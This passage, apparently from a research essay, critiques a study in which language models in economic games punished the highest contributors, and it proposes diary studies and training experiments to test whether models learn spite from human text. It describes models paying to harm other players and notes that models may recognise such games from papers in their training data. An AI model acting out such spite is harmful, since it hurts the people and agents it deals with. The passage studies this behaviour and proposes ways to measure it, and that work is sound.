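Teo suggests that the models reflexively target whoever contributes most, because the pattern appeared in the first round, before anyone had been punished. But it appeared then in only two of the three model sizes, and in the third (7 billion parameters) the first-round relationship between contribution and punishment was reversed. The results also shifted when Teo changed the wording, and the software counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish, so confusion explains the results at least as well as malice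 does.

In the same study, models that had only been pretrained contributed less in the first round than versions trained to follow instructions. This fits the idea that later training makes models more cooperative than the text alone would, although the two kinds of model received differently worded prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

The games are evidence against predicting a model's behaviour from human averages. They can't show whether spiteful text affects that behaviour, because nobody varied the text the models learned from.

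### A direct test

Researchers could measure the step from acts to text by asking people to keep diaries of how they treat others and are treated in return, and comparing these with what people from the same population write online. Coders would read a random sample of passages in which someone harms another person and record whether the harm was provoked, what the person gave up to do it, whether it really happened and whether the writer approved. This would give an estimate of k, at least for acts that people are willing to admit to in a diary. It would also show whether writers usually attribute spite to human villains, to machines or to ordinary people with a grievance.

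Finding out how accounts of spite in training text affect a model requires a training experiment. Researchers could train copies of a model on collections of text that differ only in whether they contain no accounts of unprovoked spite, the usual amount or several times as much. Other versions could hold the amount constant and change whether the writer condemns the spite, whether the story is fiction and whether the spiteful character is an AI. Each copy would then get the same later training, since an effect that disappears during it matters much less.

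Choosing a model size is difficult. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* argues that even a small, simple collection of text is probably enough to give a model biases, which would make such experiments cheap, but a very small model may not understand the games. A larger model would be expensive to train from scratch. Researchers could instead continue training an existing model on added documents, as Kutasov and colleagues did with stories about well-behaved AIs, but that cannot remove what the model has already learned about spite.

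The final test should follow the best human experiments. The model could pay to harm or help a harmless player who is no richer than it is, and researchers would vary the price and the damage to rule out mistakes and a wish to be ahead. Papers about these games are probably in the training data, so researchers should also disguise the choices, for instance as decisions about a shared budget at work. If copies trained on more spiteful text paid for harm more often across all these versions, even after later training, that would directly support the inference that models learn spite from human text.
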